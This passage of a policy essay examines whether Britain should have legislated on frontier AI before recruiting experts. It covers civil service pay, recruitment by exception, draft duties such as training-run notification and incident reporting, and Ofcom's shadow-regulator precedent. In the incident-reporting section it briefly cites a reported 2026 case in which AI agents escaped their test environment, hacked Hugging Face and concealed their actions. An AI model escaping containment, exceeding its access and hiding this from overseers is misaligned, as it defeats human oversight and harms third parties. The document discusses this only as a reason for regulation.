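One objection is that frontier researchers had already joined the Taskforce and its successor, the AI Safety Institute, without a statute. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee itself praised the Institute's "impressive and growing team", and the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that the government had "amassed a talented group of expert advisers in Whitehall".

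A narrower claim survives, that a law would have attracted people the Taskforce did not, such as investigators, enforcement lawyers and technical staff for the existing regulators. The Taskforce had £100 million and the Prime Minister's personal support, while fourteen regulators had £10 million between them, so some of the gap in recruitment was due to money. The Taskforce's success therefore makes *E* in the waiting test smaller than it looked in June 2023.

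A law can also create posts that nobody fills. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials do not invest in expertise if the pay gap is large enough to outweigh the attraction of discretion. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, which the MPs quoted, found that some British regulators "have had their responsibilities extended without an increase in resources to match". An Act that created an AI regulator but left its budget and pay to the Treasury could easily repeat this, and an understaffed body would then be making decisions about powerful models. The case for legislating first therefore depends on the Act covering funding and pay as well as duties.

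Fees have their own drawback when there are few firms to charge. Labour's manifesto promised rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and a regulator funded by so few would lose much of its income if one left. Ritchie and colleagues warn that companies might leave the UK, a relatively small market, rather than meet requirements they do not already follow. Officials whose salaries depend on those companies might be lenient with them. Still, a compulsory fee gives a company less leverage over a regulator than voluntary access to its models, which the company can withdraw. A government grant could also supplement the fees, as it does at the Information Commissioner's Office.

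### An early Act with later duties

The middle position is to pass an enabling act early but start its duties on developers only once the regulator has enough staff. The regulator could hire, charge fees and request information from Royal Assent, and its new experts would help write the regulations on testing and release.

A private member's bill introduced in 2023 shows roughly how such a law might look. ETO AGORA reproduces its text under the title *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024* (2024), although the bill never became an Act. It provided for an AI Authority, which ministers would consult before making regulations that required businesses to appoint a responsible AI officer. But that duty covered any business that "develops, deploys or uses AI", which could mean most of the economy. Ritchie and colleagues propose something closer to the middle position, a flexible regulator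 that would apply broad principles to the development of the most advanced AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a position paper written with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommends providing funding, expertise and powers together, but to existing regulators.

People who would rather hire first object that even a short Act has to say whom it covers. Ritchie and colleagues suggest starting with models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but they expect this threshold to need adjusting and supplementing with other measures, partly because some models now improve by using more computing power when they answer. Ministers could change a threshold through regulations, but Parliament would have to give them wide powers, and it examines regulations less closely than bills. Others doubt that a new regulator is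 needed. In a parliamentary debate in June 2026, a Conservative speaker opposed a single AI regulator and preferred to leave the principles to existing regulators, while praising the AI Security Institute's testing (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The law-first side worries instead that the duties might never start. If ministers can wait until the regulator has enough staff, they can put off duties they dislike by hiring slowly. In PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, one parliamentarian complained of asking when DSIT would consult on frontier AI regulation and getting no date. Powers that are not yet in force may also attract fewer experts, since the official in Gailmard and Patty's model invests in expertise because she expects to use her discretion. It would help to bring the information powers into force immediately and delay only the duties that need skilled enforcement.

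A fixed start date for those duties would address the fear of endless delay, but if recruitment failed, an understaffed regulator would have to make the decisions that worry people who want to hire experts first. Parliament could instead set a date and require ministers to win a vote to postpone it, which would force them to explain in public why the regulator still lacked experts.

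## How much expertise different legal duties require

A law on frontier AI involves three tasks: drafting each duty, running it from day to day and, for some duties only, judging whether a model is safe enough to release. In 2023 ministers mostly spoke as if understanding AI well enough to legislate were a single requirement. An enabling act can bring its duties into force on different dates, so its drafters need to know how many experts each duty requires, and when.

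Policy officials draft legislation with parliamentary counsel, the government lawyers who write bills. They need a few technical advisers, who can be outsiders, for some months before the bill reaches Parliament. Administering a legal duty requires caseworkers, investigators and lawyers from the day it comes into force, plus a few colleagues who can tell when a developer's technical report doesn't make sense. To judge a model's safety, a government needs dozens of experts, some to design tests and run them on an unreleased system and others who specialise in fields such as virology and network security. It needs them for every new model, but not until it first has to decide about a release.

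*Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, is closer to the ministers' view. It argues that governing institutions need more technical expertise at every stage, from setting priorities to enforcement, and that gaps in tools and talent could make rules counterproductive. That is plausible, but the amount of expertise a government needs can differ from stage to stage.

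### The bill the Commons committee wanted

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's call for legislation, which ministers turned down in November 2023, was mainly about existing regulators rather than frontier models. The committee asked for a tightly focused AI bill that August in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), and named only one measure, the due-regard duty on existing regulators. It thought the white paper's commitment to that duty was enough to justify a bill.

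Its other reasons were mostly about time. The session of Parliament starting that November would be the last before a general election, and the committee thought that if the government didn't legislate then, a new law was unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By then the EU's AI Act might have become "the de facto standard". The MPs also thought that the white paper's approach already risked falling behind the technology, and that a bill would help Sunak make the UK a leader in AI governance. The delay was longer than they forecast. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), recorded in October 2026 that the government had still not introduced its promised legislation on the most powerful models.

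Parliamentary counsel could have drafted a due-regard duty in a few lines without a frontier researcher's help. Applying it would have been harder, because each regulator would have had to work out what fairness or explainability meant in its own field, so the committee asked for a review of regulators' resources and powers. The committee's argument is a good one against the claim that the government could not have legislated on AI at all in 2023, but it does not settle whether ministers could have written duties for frontier developers.

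### A minimal bill for November 2023

Suppose ministers had introduced a short bill, simpler than a real one would be, that required frontier developers to notify the government of large training runs, give government testers access to models, report serious incidents, and obey an order to stop a release. Parliament would have had about six months to pass it, because Sunak called an election for July 2024 and bills not passed by late May lapsed.

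Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined whether the technology exists to comply with four comparable duties (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and whether government has the people and institutions to run each one. They wrote mainly about the United States. They also warned against a rush to heavy regulation, so their more favourable findings on lighter duties carry some weight.

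To draft the notification duty, officials have to choose a measure of size. The usual choice is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which for a standard language model is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model learns from. A developer planning a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens can calculate in advance that training will take about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and an official can check the sum. DSIT suggested such a duty in the white paper, before its only frontier researcher joined. Tying the duty to Britain is harder, since developers do much of their training abroad. The bill might cover anyone who offers a model to British customers, but settling that question requires lawyers rather than AI experts.

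A few caseworkers could run the register if the threshold were high. Guha and colleagues warn that broad criteria would overwhelm a regulator, given that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already hosted more than 120,000. They also expect companies to design products that avoid any threshold, as Nvidia did when it made a slower chip for China that fell below an American export limit. If the threshold were too low, developers of harmless models would have to register needlessly, and if it were too high, the government would not be told about some dangerous models. Ministers could correct either mistake through regulations.

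In July 2023, Sunak told a parliamentary committee that, at least at first, government could "probably do lots of this without legislation" by evaluating models and getting access to them. A law requiring access would have to define it, since access can mean anything from sending prompts to removing a model's safeguards. If drafters were unsure what testers would need, they could require whatever access was reasonably necessary and let developers appeal. Guha and colleagues point out that an agency can impose disclosure duties without understanding the finer points of how models work, because it can demand everything "relevant" or "material". The agency's staff still have to know what to ask for and how to check it.

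The access duty requires the most specialists, but the Taskforce was hiring those people anyway, and a law would have added mainly lawyers and security staff. But a drafting error could do lasting damage. If the bill let testers copy a model onto a poorly protected government computer and someone stole it, no later regulation could undo the theft. A cautious drafter would have kept the testing on the developer's own systems.

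Guha and colleagues are most encouraging about incident reporting, which they recommend as a first step because it needs only limited technical and institutional capacity, and because American regulators already run similar schemes for medicines, aviation and workplace safety. The difficulty is in defining an incident. A drafter in 2023 might well have thought only of harm from models already on the market. A duty limited to those models could have missed an incident Rough describes from the summer of 2026, when agents from an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation, hacked into Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. Ministers could have widened the definition afterwards, but they would have missed any reports that the narrower definition had excluded until then.

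Companies may also fail to report. Guha and colleagues cite a study of American clinical trials which found that almost 55% of the sample had broken the federal rules on reporting results. Fines could reach thousands of dollars a day, yet officials avoided punishing anyone. Solving that problem requires investigators and lawyers whose superiors will back them, rather than AI researchers.

The stop order is easy to draft. Parliament could let a minister block a release that he or she reasonably believed would create a serious risk to life or national security. Deciding when a model meets that threshold is much harder. Guha and colleagues explain why in their discussion of licensing, which requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Engineers can design a crash test because they know how people drive, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Developers also update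 models often, so a licensing body has to decide which changes need fresh approval. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment*, a November 2023 policy brief on the same research, warned that a licensing agency and its standards would take "months, if not years" to establish.

A stop power is less demanding for officials than licensing because they use it only in exceptional cases. If six developers each release four models a year, a licensing body must make 24 decisions, not counting updates, while a minister with a stop power may not have to make any. But any order would have to withstand a court challenge from a company with excellent experts of its own. Blocking a harmless model hurts its users and its developer, and failing to block a dangerous one could lead to deaths. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run it.

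The staff numbers below are rough guesses for a scheme covering about six developers. American plans from the same period give a sense of scale. Guha and colleagues cite a Justice Department request for 24 staff, including 15 lawyers, to protect civil rights from AI, and a plan by the consumer finance regulator to hire 25 technologists.

| Duty | Technical advisers for drafting | Staff to run it | Frontier specialists among them |
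|---|---|---|---|
| Notify government of large training runs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Report serious incidents | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Give testers access | 3 | 40 | 30 |
| Obey an order to stop a release | 5 | 25 extra | 10 extra |

By these guesses, notification and incident reporting together would have occupied five frontier specialists. Losing five of its ten experts in the autumn of 2023 would have hampered the Taskforce, but the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers before any of these duties was likely to be in force. Even if the two duties had needed ten specialists, the institute could have staffed them with about a third of its researchers. It would have struggled only with the stop order, which would also have required enforcement lawyers that the institute was not set up to employ.

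### Duties written in the United States

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, four days after Sunak's speech. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of safety tests. The drafters did not know where the reporting threshold should be in the long run, so they set a stopgap of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Commerce Department had to replace the stopgap with better technical conditions and keep them up to date.

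They dealt with the lack of testing standards in much the same way. Until a federal standards body issued guidance on red-team testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, companies had to submit the results of any such tests they had already run for listed dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication. This let the government collect evidence before it knew what made a test good.

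The Commerce Department issued a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. In September it proposed quarterly reports on each quarter's activity and plans for the following six months (Federal Register, 2024). Omaar (2024) objected to the proposal's computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a response from the think tank Center for Data Innovation. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

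The duty therefore lasted less than 15 months, too short to show whether the reports made anyone safer. But it showed that a government could write a notification duty and start collecting information within three months. The Americans were helped by the Defense Production Act of 1950, which already let the president demand information from industry, and by a Commerce Department office that ran industrial surveys. Britain would have needed a bill to create a comparable duty, although a later government could not then have cancelled it by executive action alone.

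California took longer to legislate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill on frontier models in September 2024 and asked a group of outside academics for advice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the group, also co-wrote Guha's study. A year later Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

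Under California's Act, each company writes its own safety standard and the state has to prove only that the company broke it, so legislators did not have to decide what makes a model safe. This requires much less expertise, but a company can set itself an easy standard. The Act came into force in January 2026 and the state's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the law works.

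British ministers could cite California as some support for delay, since a year's pause and expert advice there produced a law the governor was willing to sign. But the experts were mostly academics on loan, and the state did not build a testing institute before passing the law.

### Whether the easy duties are worth having

Ministers could reply that notification and reporting duties are easy to write because they achieve so little. Telling the government about a training run does not make the model safer, and the government may not be able to trust what it is told. Guha and colleagues give the example of American food labels. Regulators had given up random checks, and government auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. A register of AI models that nobody could check would have the same weakness.

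This is a fair criticism of notification on its own. If it were combined with an access duty, testers would know when to expect a new model and could compare the developer's account with what they found. A register would also help officials identify the model in an incident report. Incident reporting is useful even without the other duties, because it can reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Knowledge of those dangers is part of the understanding ministers said they were waiting for, so in the waiting test it belongs under *E*, the expertise that legal powers bring in.

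Ministers could also argue that any threshold written in 2023 would soon have been out of date. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after three years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (10²⁶ ÷ 27) and would not have to tell anyone. Guha and colleagues expected this kind of problem because small models were already catching up with larger ones.

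Yet California used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations again in 2025. It included the computing used to adjust a model after its initial training, and applied its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU, whose AI Office enforces its rules for general-purpose models, chose a lower threshold of 10²⁵ and let the European Commission change it. A British threshold set in 2023 would probably still have identified the leading developers two years later, but it would have missed more and more models that matched earlier frontier abilities with less computing.

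A state with enough experts can measure those abilities directly. Defense One (2026) reported that, under an American order of June 2026, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service says the order set up a voluntary scheme and did not introduce licensing. An ability test reflects the danger more closely than a count of operations, but DSIT could not have run one in 2023. A British Act could have started by counting operations and let ministers change the measure once they had the staff.

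Both objections are weakest against the duties to provide access and report incidents. Neither duty needs a numerical threshold, because Parliament could have let ministers name the few companies covered, and both would have given officials information that companies might otherwise withhold. Notification is useful mainly to support these two duties.

The stop order would be the most useful duty in an emergency, and it is the one duty that the shortage of experts was a good reason to delay. Parliament could still have passed the power and left it dormant, though ministers might never have used it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, and Rough found in October that they had not used those powers.

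A narrower stop order could have started sooner. Parliament could have borrowed California's method and let ministers block a release only when the model failed the developer's own published safety tests. By the time of Sunak's speech, some developers had begun to publish limits on what they would release. Guha and colleagues mention that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, committed in September 2023 not to deploy models that showed potential for catastrophic misuse. Officials would need fewer experts to hold a company to such a promise than to judge a model's safety from scratch, although companies might promise less once ministers could enforce their promises.

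## Why government struggled to hire AI specialists

Running a register of large models and collecting incident reports might have taken five frontier AI specialists, and testing models a few dozen. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology struggled to find even that many, although the civil service employed more than half a million people in 2023. Ministers could fix much of the problem themselves if pay limits and slow recruitment kept researchers away, but only Parliament could fix it if they stayed away because officials had no power over AI companies.

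### How the civil service sets pay

A civil servant's pay depends mainly on grade. Departments set salaries for grades below the senior civil service, within yearly limits from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. For senior staff, ministers send evidence to an independent review body, consider its recommendations and decide the award. The UK government's *Government evidence to the Senior Salaries Review Body* (2025) proposed that the senior pay bill grow by no more than 2.5%, with no extra money for departments to fund the increase. The FDA, the senior civil servants' union, reported in May 2026 that the final award was 2.5% on base pay, another 1% to help people move up their pay range, and a £5,000 rise in the minimum salary for each band.

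Grades mostly reflect responsibility for staff, budgets and advice to ministers. This suits administrators better than scientists, because an outstanding researcher who manages nobody would normally sit in a middle grade. A digital pay framework partly corrects this by letting departments pay more for scarce technical skills, usually through an allowance on top of the salary for the grade. Emran Mian, the top official at DSIT, told the Public Accounts Committee in the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) that 36 organisations had adopted the framework by May 2026. In 2023, any new salary of £150,000 or more also generally needed approval from a minister, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury.

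Under this system, the AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement for its head, *Director AISI*, listed a salary of £100,000 to £162,500, plus an employer's pension contribution of 28.97%, worth about £47,000 a year at the top of the range. A month later, the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). The maximum pay was almost the same, although the second job has little to do with testing frontier models.

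### Unfilled digital posts

Government had trouble filling ordinary digital jobs too. In March 2023, the month of the white paper, the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that 37% of digital recruitment campaigns had failed (*Digital transformation in government*, 2023). Departments had 4,100 digital vacancies in October 2022, up from 3,900 that April. The National Audit Office pointed to a national shortage of digital skills and the higher pay skilled people could get elsewhere.

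About half of the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The earlier figure counts whole campaigns rather than individual posts, so comparing the two does not prove that recruitment got worse. A campaign that filled six of its ten engineering posts might count as a success even though 40% of the posts stayed empty. The committee also cited a survey in which 70% of government bodies said that difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills was holding back their use of AI.

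Government was also short of security specialists, whom an AI regulator would need. Computer Weekly reported that the National Audit Office had found one in three government cyber security roles vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. Departments blamed salaries and the civil service's recruitment process.

The gap had not closed by the summer of 2026. The National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026) recorded that digital and technology skills were still among the civil service's biggest shortages. Digital staff made up about 5% of the workforce, up from 4% in the 2023 audit, compared with 8% to 12% in industry. Mian (2026) told the Public Accounts Committee that the government wanted to reach 10% by 2030. In a civil service of 555,000, that would mean roughly 28,000 more digital staff. The Government Digital Service had planned to launch a strategy for this in June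 2026, but Mian still called it forthcoming in mid-July.

Mian also admitted that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts". He was writing mainly about staff to modernise public services, who do not need to know how to regulate a frontier developer. But the lack of forecasts is also a problem for anyone who wants the government to hire enough experts before legislating, because a government that has not worked out how many it needs cannot tell when it has enough.

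Most of these figures concern software developers, data analysts and security engineers, so they are limited evidence about frontier researchers. They do show that the civil service's problems with pay and recruitment predated its interest in frontier AI and affected other technical roles too. Filling 4,100 posts takes years of training and pay reform, but a small team with the Prime Minister's support could persuade thirty frontier researchers to join one at a time.

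### What the Taskforce had to compete with

In his second report for the Frontier AI Taskforce, in October 2023, Hogarth gave three reasons why recruitment was his hardest task. Pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned in recent years", and the prestige of leading AI organisations and the chance to learn there were also "a huge draw". He gave no salary figures, so the best guide to pay is the tenfold offers he had described to the House of Lords in September.

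For a researcher on £100,000, the bottom of the range that AISI later advertised for its director, a tenfold offer would be £1 million. Adding the government's pension contribution would bring the public package to about £129,000, still less than a seventh of the offer. The gap for most technical jobs was much smaller. The Public Accounts Committee gave the example of technical architects, who design how an organisation's computer systems fit together and could earn 35%, or £30,000, more in the private sector. A good allowance could close most of that gap, but the civil service was unlikely to approve one large enough to match a £1 million offer.

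Hogarth's multiple may overstate the pay gap, because it describes offers to people companies were trying to keep, presumably among the most sought after. He also had a reason to emphasise how hard his job was. Even if the true multiple was three or four, the government could not have outbid the companies.

Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce could "compete on mission" because it was the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Researchers were also drawn to leading companies by the chance to learn there, so the Taskforce needed to offer them comparable resources. It had been promised early access to companies' models, and it helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that would let government researchers run larger safety experiments. Hogarth also found that AI researchers had been privately urging people they knew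 to join.

The Taskforce did not need an Act to recruit its team. The team's growth in its first year suggests that interesting and useful work made up for a large loss of income, at least for a few dozen people. It is weaker evidence that the same appeal would work for hundreds, since the Taskforce probably hired the most willing people first.

### Appointment on merit

Civil service recruitment is slow partly because the law limits how officials may choose candidates. Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires appointment on merit after fair and open competition, a principle dating from the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854. The rule guards against ministers giving jobs to friends or supporters. An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, publishes the detailed requirements. One of its commissioners chairs each competition for posts at director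 level and above. Departments run the other competitions, which the Commission audits.

Applicants for the post of AISI director in 2026 had to submit a CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates then faced an informal public-style conversation, a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a panel interview, and the successful candidate needed security clearance. This process is sensible for choosing the leader of a sensitive organisation but poorly suited to hiring a research engineer who already has another offer. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that leading AI specialists were used to starting work about a week after applying.

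Section 12 of the same Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The ten categories of exception include temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024), departments made 6,977 of their 98,328 appointments by exception in 2023–24, or about 7%.

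One of the review's examples resembles the Taskforce's problem. A department needed an engineer who knew how to run untrusted software safely inside a sealed-off system, but it could not match industry pay. It brought one in on secondment, under which the outside employer normally remains the person's employer. Secondments can therefore get round the pay scale, but a secondee from an AI company would have a conflict of interest when judging that company's models.

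In *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, Kate Owen, then interim chief executive of the Civil Service Commission, named AI as a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit". Departments could approve most exceptions themselves, but needed the Commission's consent if the salary was £97,000 or more, whatever the grade, or if the appointment would last more than two years. This made it harder to combine high pay with fast recruitment. A department that raised a fairly junior researcher's salary to £100,000 to compete with industry would have to make the same kind of case to the Commission as for a director.

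### Class Approvals

AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. DSIT argued that the institute had an urgent job to do and needed skills unavailable elsewhere in government. Together, AISI and the Commission tested "Class Approvals", in which the Commission agreed in advance to a type of role and a method of assessing candidates. AISI could then hire a small number of people who met these terms, without the Commission having to consider a new kind of case each time.

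AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, keep to the agreed types of role, and report regularly on its appointments. The Commission monitored AISI's compliance and, once satisfied, expanded the pilot and let DSIT make more appointments by exception. By January 2026, the Commission had extended the approach to other organisations.

The Commission gives no figures for how many people AISI hired through the scheme or how much time it saved, and both bodies had an interest in calling it a success. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology adviser, said it had helped the institute compete for "globally sought-after talent". The scheme cannot explain the Taskforce's first hires, who arrived in 2023. But it shows that when AISI asked for a faster way to recruit, the regulator found one under an Act that had been in force for years, without Parliament having to amend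 it.

Hiring by exception was faster, but it weakened a safeguard against favouritism. Public interest in several appointments led the Commission to review the exceptions that departments had approved for themselves in July and August 2024. It was largely satisfied with their procedures, but found that some had asked for the maximum two years without explaining why they could not hold an open competition sooner. An institute that judges powerful companies and also hires from them especially needs to show that it chose its staff fairly. The interviews and reporting were reasonable conditions for a quicker decision.

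### Keeping the people who joined

An appointment by exception is usually for a fixed period, and in most circumstances departments could approve a maximum of two years on their own authority. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* sets out when departments need the Commission's prior approval, including for any extension of a senior or highly paid appointment that the Commission had already agreed. One category of exception allows departments to make some appointees permanent, but the Commission's 2024 review describes it as covering people hired through temporary appointments or government employment programmes, and does not mention those hired for highly specialist skills. Someone outside these groups who wants to stay permanently may have to win an open competition for a job they are already doing.

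If an institute had 30 researchers on two-year contracts with evenly spaced start dates, 15 contracts would end every year, and the institute would have to renew them or find replacements. Managers would spend much of their time on recruitment, and people who had just learned how government works would leave. This turnover would harm a regulator more than a research team, because an investigation can outlast a contract and a company could wait for the official who understood its models to leave.

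Fixed terms can also reduce the incentive to learn, as Gailmard and Patty's model predicts for officials unsure of keeping their jobs. A frontier researcher who expects to leave in two years has little reason to master evidence rules or enforcement procedure.

Some specialists may prefer a short stay in government, since a researcher might accept a large pay cut for two years but not for ten. New arrivals can also bring more current knowledge, which matters because knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly. The Cabinet Office and DSIT told the Public Accounts Committee that they wanted more secondments and "tours of duty" between government and industry.

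There is little evidence about who left, and the Commission's account of Class Approvals has no departure figures. Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023, had become chief technology officer by the time of the AI Safety Institute's progress report in May 2024, and was still at the institute in January 2026. But one senior appointment is little evidence of whether the engineers below her stayed. For the director's post, the institute held an open competition and asked for a commitment of at least three years, but the advertisement said this was an expectation and not contractually binding.

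If departures proved high, the case for legislating first would be stronger, because a permanent statutory body can offer longer careers. But the two-year limit comes from the rules on exceptions, and the government could create permanent civil service posts without an AI Act if it was willing to pay for them and run competitions.

### A shortage partly of the government's own making

On 13 September 2023, six weeks before Sunak's speech, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee warned in *Digital transformation in government* (2023) that digital skills shortages, "including those self-inflicted through headcount cuts", could cost much more in the long run. The government estimated that the civil service had less than half the digital staff it needed. Yet departments had restricted the number of digital posts, and the number of digital apprentices had fallen from 800 in October 2021 to 637 in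 December 2022.

Similar controls were still restricting hiring in 2026. In his May letter to the Public Accounts Committee, Mian wrote that departments might be unable to hire permanent digital staff even when they had a clear need and the money to pay them. They relied on contractors and agency workers instead. He estimated that replacing these workers with permanent staff on the digital pay framework would save £105.5 million a year, so controls meant to limit spending were in some cases increasing it.

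This argument applies less well to frontier AI. An apprentice who started in 2021 would not have been testing the most advanced models by 2023, and the headcount cuts do not show that DSIT turned away researchers it could have hired. Few people anywhere had trained or studied such models. The government did not create that scarcity or decide what technology companies could afford to pay. It also had good reasons to control salaries, because paying one researcher £1 million would cause resentment among colleagues and be hard to defend to taxpayers.

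The government chose when to start looking for AI specialists. Section 12 had been available since 2010, and the Taskforce found its first ten experts within 11 weeks once ministers gave it money, a well-connected chair and permission to recruit differently. Ministers could have set up a smaller team a year or two earlier. Hiring would still have been hard, but DSIT would probably have had more than one frontier researcher at the start of summer 2023.

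Although the government caused the shortage, a short delay could still be justified, because a badly drafted law would have done the same damage whoever was to blame. The shortage is a weaker excuse for a long delay, because ministers controlled the budgets, posts and approvals that could end it.

The main obstacles that government could remove were administrative, and it removed several without passing an AI bill. In the waiting test, this lowers *E*, the expertise that only a law would bring, as the Taskforce's early hiring also does.

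### Pay outside the civil service

Supporters of legislating first can answer that special permissions are a fragile basis for a permanent regulator, and that Parliament could have created one outside the civil service, free to set its own pay and exempt from the merit rule in the 2010 Act. The Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom work this way. But legislation does not automatically give a regulator this freedom, since the Competition and Markets Authority has extensive statutory powers and its staff are still civil servants.

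A few job advertisements give only a rough idea of how much more an independent body can pay. In 2026 the National Audit Office, which is a statutory body outside the civil service but not a regulator, advertised for a *Chief Digital and Information Officer* at £165,000 to £185,000. The bottom of that range was above the maximum salary for AISI's director, and the top was about 14% above that maximum. The difference could matter to an enforcement lawyer or an experienced manager choosing between public bodies, but it would matter little to someone whom an AI company had offered ten times as much.

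Statutory regulators also have trouble hiring. The National Audit Office's 2026 review noted that environmental regulators had struggled to recruit and keep specialists, which affected their inspections. These regulators already had the legal powers and important work that supposedly attract experts. Freedom to set pay also helps less under a spending cap like Ofcom's. An AI regulator under such a cap that doubled the pay of its 20 best-paid researchers would have to cut at least 20 other jobs that paid the researchers' old salary, and those might well be the investigators and lawyers it needed to enforce the law.

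## How Ofcom built its online safety staff before and after the Act

Ofcom, the communications regulator, hired hundreds of people to enforce the Online Safety Act before Parliament had passed it, including some from the technology companies it was going to regulate. By March 2023, seven months before Royal Assent, 346 of its staff were working on the new rules. In those years Ofcom was a shadow regulator, a body that hires and prepares for a regulatory role before its legal powers begin. It is the main British precedent for how a frontier AI regulator might have recruited its staff.

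### From appointment to Royal Assent

The government published its plans for online safety in April 2019. In February 2020 it said it was "minded to" make Ofcom the regulator, and it confirmed the choice that December. The planned law would require social media companies, search engines and pornography sites to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. Ofcom would write codes of practice explaining how companies could comply, supervise the riskiest services and fine those that broke the rules.

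In July 2020 Ofcom estimated that it would need almost 350 online safety staff by 2023-24, according to the National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023). That was equivalent to more than a third of its existing workforce of about 960. Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told the Public Accounts Committee that the team had "no more than 20 or 30 people" when ministers confirmed Ofcom's appointment as regulator (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

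Ofcom also gained experience from enforcing narrower rules than those in the planned law. Since November 2020 it had regulated video-sharing platforms established in the UK, about 20 companies including TikTok. It could demand information from them and fined one that did not respond. In its first year in this role, Ofcom learned that it needed closer contact with companies and better data from them. It therefore created a supervision unit for online safety, which was one reason its staffing estimate later rose.

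The bill took longer than ministers expected. They published a draft in May 2021 and introduced the bill in March 2022, hoping for Royal Assent by February 2023. The prime minister changed twice before the bill passed, and ministers added duties on fraudulent advertising and pornography, dropped measures on material that was legal but harmful to adults, and announced further amendments in June 2023. The bill became law on 26 October 2023, the day of Sunak's speech on AI.

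These changes made it hard to know whom to hire. By February 2023 Ofcom thought it needed more than 450 people, and in July it still had not worked out how many more the June amendments would require. It told the National Audit Office that recruits might lose interest or leave if the bill took much longer. It had researched illegal content and child protection first, so it wasted little work when ministers dropped the measures on legal material for adults.

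Dawes thought the delay was "probably quite helpful" overall, because it gave Ofcom more time to prepare. Two weeks after Royal Assent, Ofcom published 1,800 pages of draft codes, guidance and evidence on illegal content. The Act gave Ofcom 18 months to finish the codes on illegal content and child protection, and Dawes told MPs that Ofcom would have needed longer if the bill had passed sooner. She said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that Ofcom met the deadline in April 2025.

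### Paying for staff before the fees began

Ofcom usually charges the industries it regulates, but it could not charge internet companies for online safety work until the new regime was in place. The government agreed to let it pay for this work with money it collects for licences to use the radio spectrum. Ofcom passes most of the licence money it does not need to the Treasury, but the Communications Act 2003 lets it keep some, with the government's approval, to meet costs it cannot recover through fees.

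Ofcom had spent about £56 million on online safety by the end of 2022-23, and expected the total to reach £169 million by the end of 2024-25. An earlier plan, which covered one year less, had put the cost at £111 million. The extra year accounted for the whole increase, and Ofcom had lowered its estimate for the original period to £103 million. Actual direct spending came to about £166 million by March 2025, according to the yearly figures in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Ofcom spent a third of this before April 2023, when the bill was still in Parliament.

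The Treasury capped Ofcom's spending. For 2023-24 the cap on online safety was £47 million, £3 million less than Ofcom's forecast, so Ofcom had to find savings. For the following year it provisionally asked for £66 million and got £63 million.

Under the Act, larger companies pay fees based on their "qualifying worldwide revenue", their global revenue from the relevant parts of the services Ofcom regulates. Ofcom expects the fees to be about 0.02% to 0.03% of this revenue each year, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties*. A company with £10 billion of such revenue would pay £2 million to £3 million. Ofcom can charge only enough to cover its costs, and fines go to the Treasury, so it cannot increase its budget by fining more companies.

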